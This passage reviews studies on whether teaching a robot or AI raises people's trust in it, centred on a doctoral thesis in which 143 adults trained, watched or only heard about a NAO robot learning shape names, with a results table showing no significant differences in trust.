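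Teachers lost less trust than supervisors when the robot made its early mistakes. They also came to trust it more with additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. They didn't deserve the extra credit, since the experimenters determined the improvement. It is also hard to argue that the teachers' trust was better calibrated, because if both groups saw equally good robots, a difference in trust can't reflect a difference in performance. Supervisors may have been too cautious and teachers closer to the truth, but checking this would require comparing their trust with the robot's actual performance on the additional tasks.

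*Positive Interactions with Intelligent Technology through Psychological Ownership* links people's preference for an AI they had trained themselves over a pre-trained one with larger gains in trust. It attributes this to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine".

By contrast, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that asking people for feedback lowered both their trust in a system and their impression of its accuracy. The system did not perform a control task. One possible reason is that people who have to correct a system pay more attention to its errors.

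*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compared teaching a robot directly with watching someone else teach it. In the experiment, 143 adults met NAO, a small humanoid robot that had to learn the names of three shapes. One group trained the robot by marking its answers right or wrong, and it learned live from these marks in about 15 attempts. A second group watched the experimenter train it, a third only heard about the training, and a fourth got no information.

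Afterwards, everyone rated the robot and played a reasoning game with it. They had to work out the shapes and colours of hidden cards from two rules they had memorized. After each answer, the robot gave its own, and the participant could change their mind. The robot followed a script in this game and used a wrong rule for the colours. All the ratings in the table are on seven-point scales:

| Before the game, participants … | People | Trust in its competence | Emotional trust | Confidence in its shapes | Confidence in its colours |
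|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained the robot | 35 | 4.06 | 4.44 | 5.61 | 3.93 |
| watched the training | 33 | 3.95 | 4.39 | 5.57 | 4.18 |
| heard about the training | 38 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| got no information | 37 | 4.24 | 4.57 | 5.91 | 4.42 |

None of the four measures differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.32 or higher), and people who knew nothing about the training had the highest average on all four. The teachers felt they had invested more of themselves in the robot, with an average of 3.10, compared with 2.06 for those who watched (p < 0.001 for the teachers against all other groups), but they did not trust it more.

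The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Based on the averages and standard deviations of teachers and observers, teaching could have raised the rating of trust in the robot's competence by about half a point or lowered it by about a third of a point. The teaching was also brief and left little room for personal choices. Tarakli points out that participants mostly followed instructions to teach the correct answers.

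This may be why the result differs from Chi and Malle's. Their participants taught appropriate behaviour instead of the names of shapes, and reported their trust repeatedly while the robot made mistakes and recovered from them. Tarakli's participants rated the robot after it had already learned an easy task. If teaching mainly makes people more forgiving of early mistakes, a single rating after successful training could miss the effect.

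Tarakli's participants did respond to how well the robot performed. Across all groups, their confidence averaged 5.6 for its shapes and 4.2 for its colours. The training had covered only shapes, but this can't explain the whole gap, because people who knew nothing about the training were also more confident in the shapes. They had probably noticed that some of the colours were wrong. Chi and Malle's 2025 paper, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*, reaches a similar conclusion.

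Trust ratings poorly predicted what people did in the game. Trust in the robot's competence and emotional trust together explained only 5% of the variation in how often participants adopted its shapes. For the colours, where following the robot could lead them to a wrong answer, neither rating significantly predicted whether they gave in.
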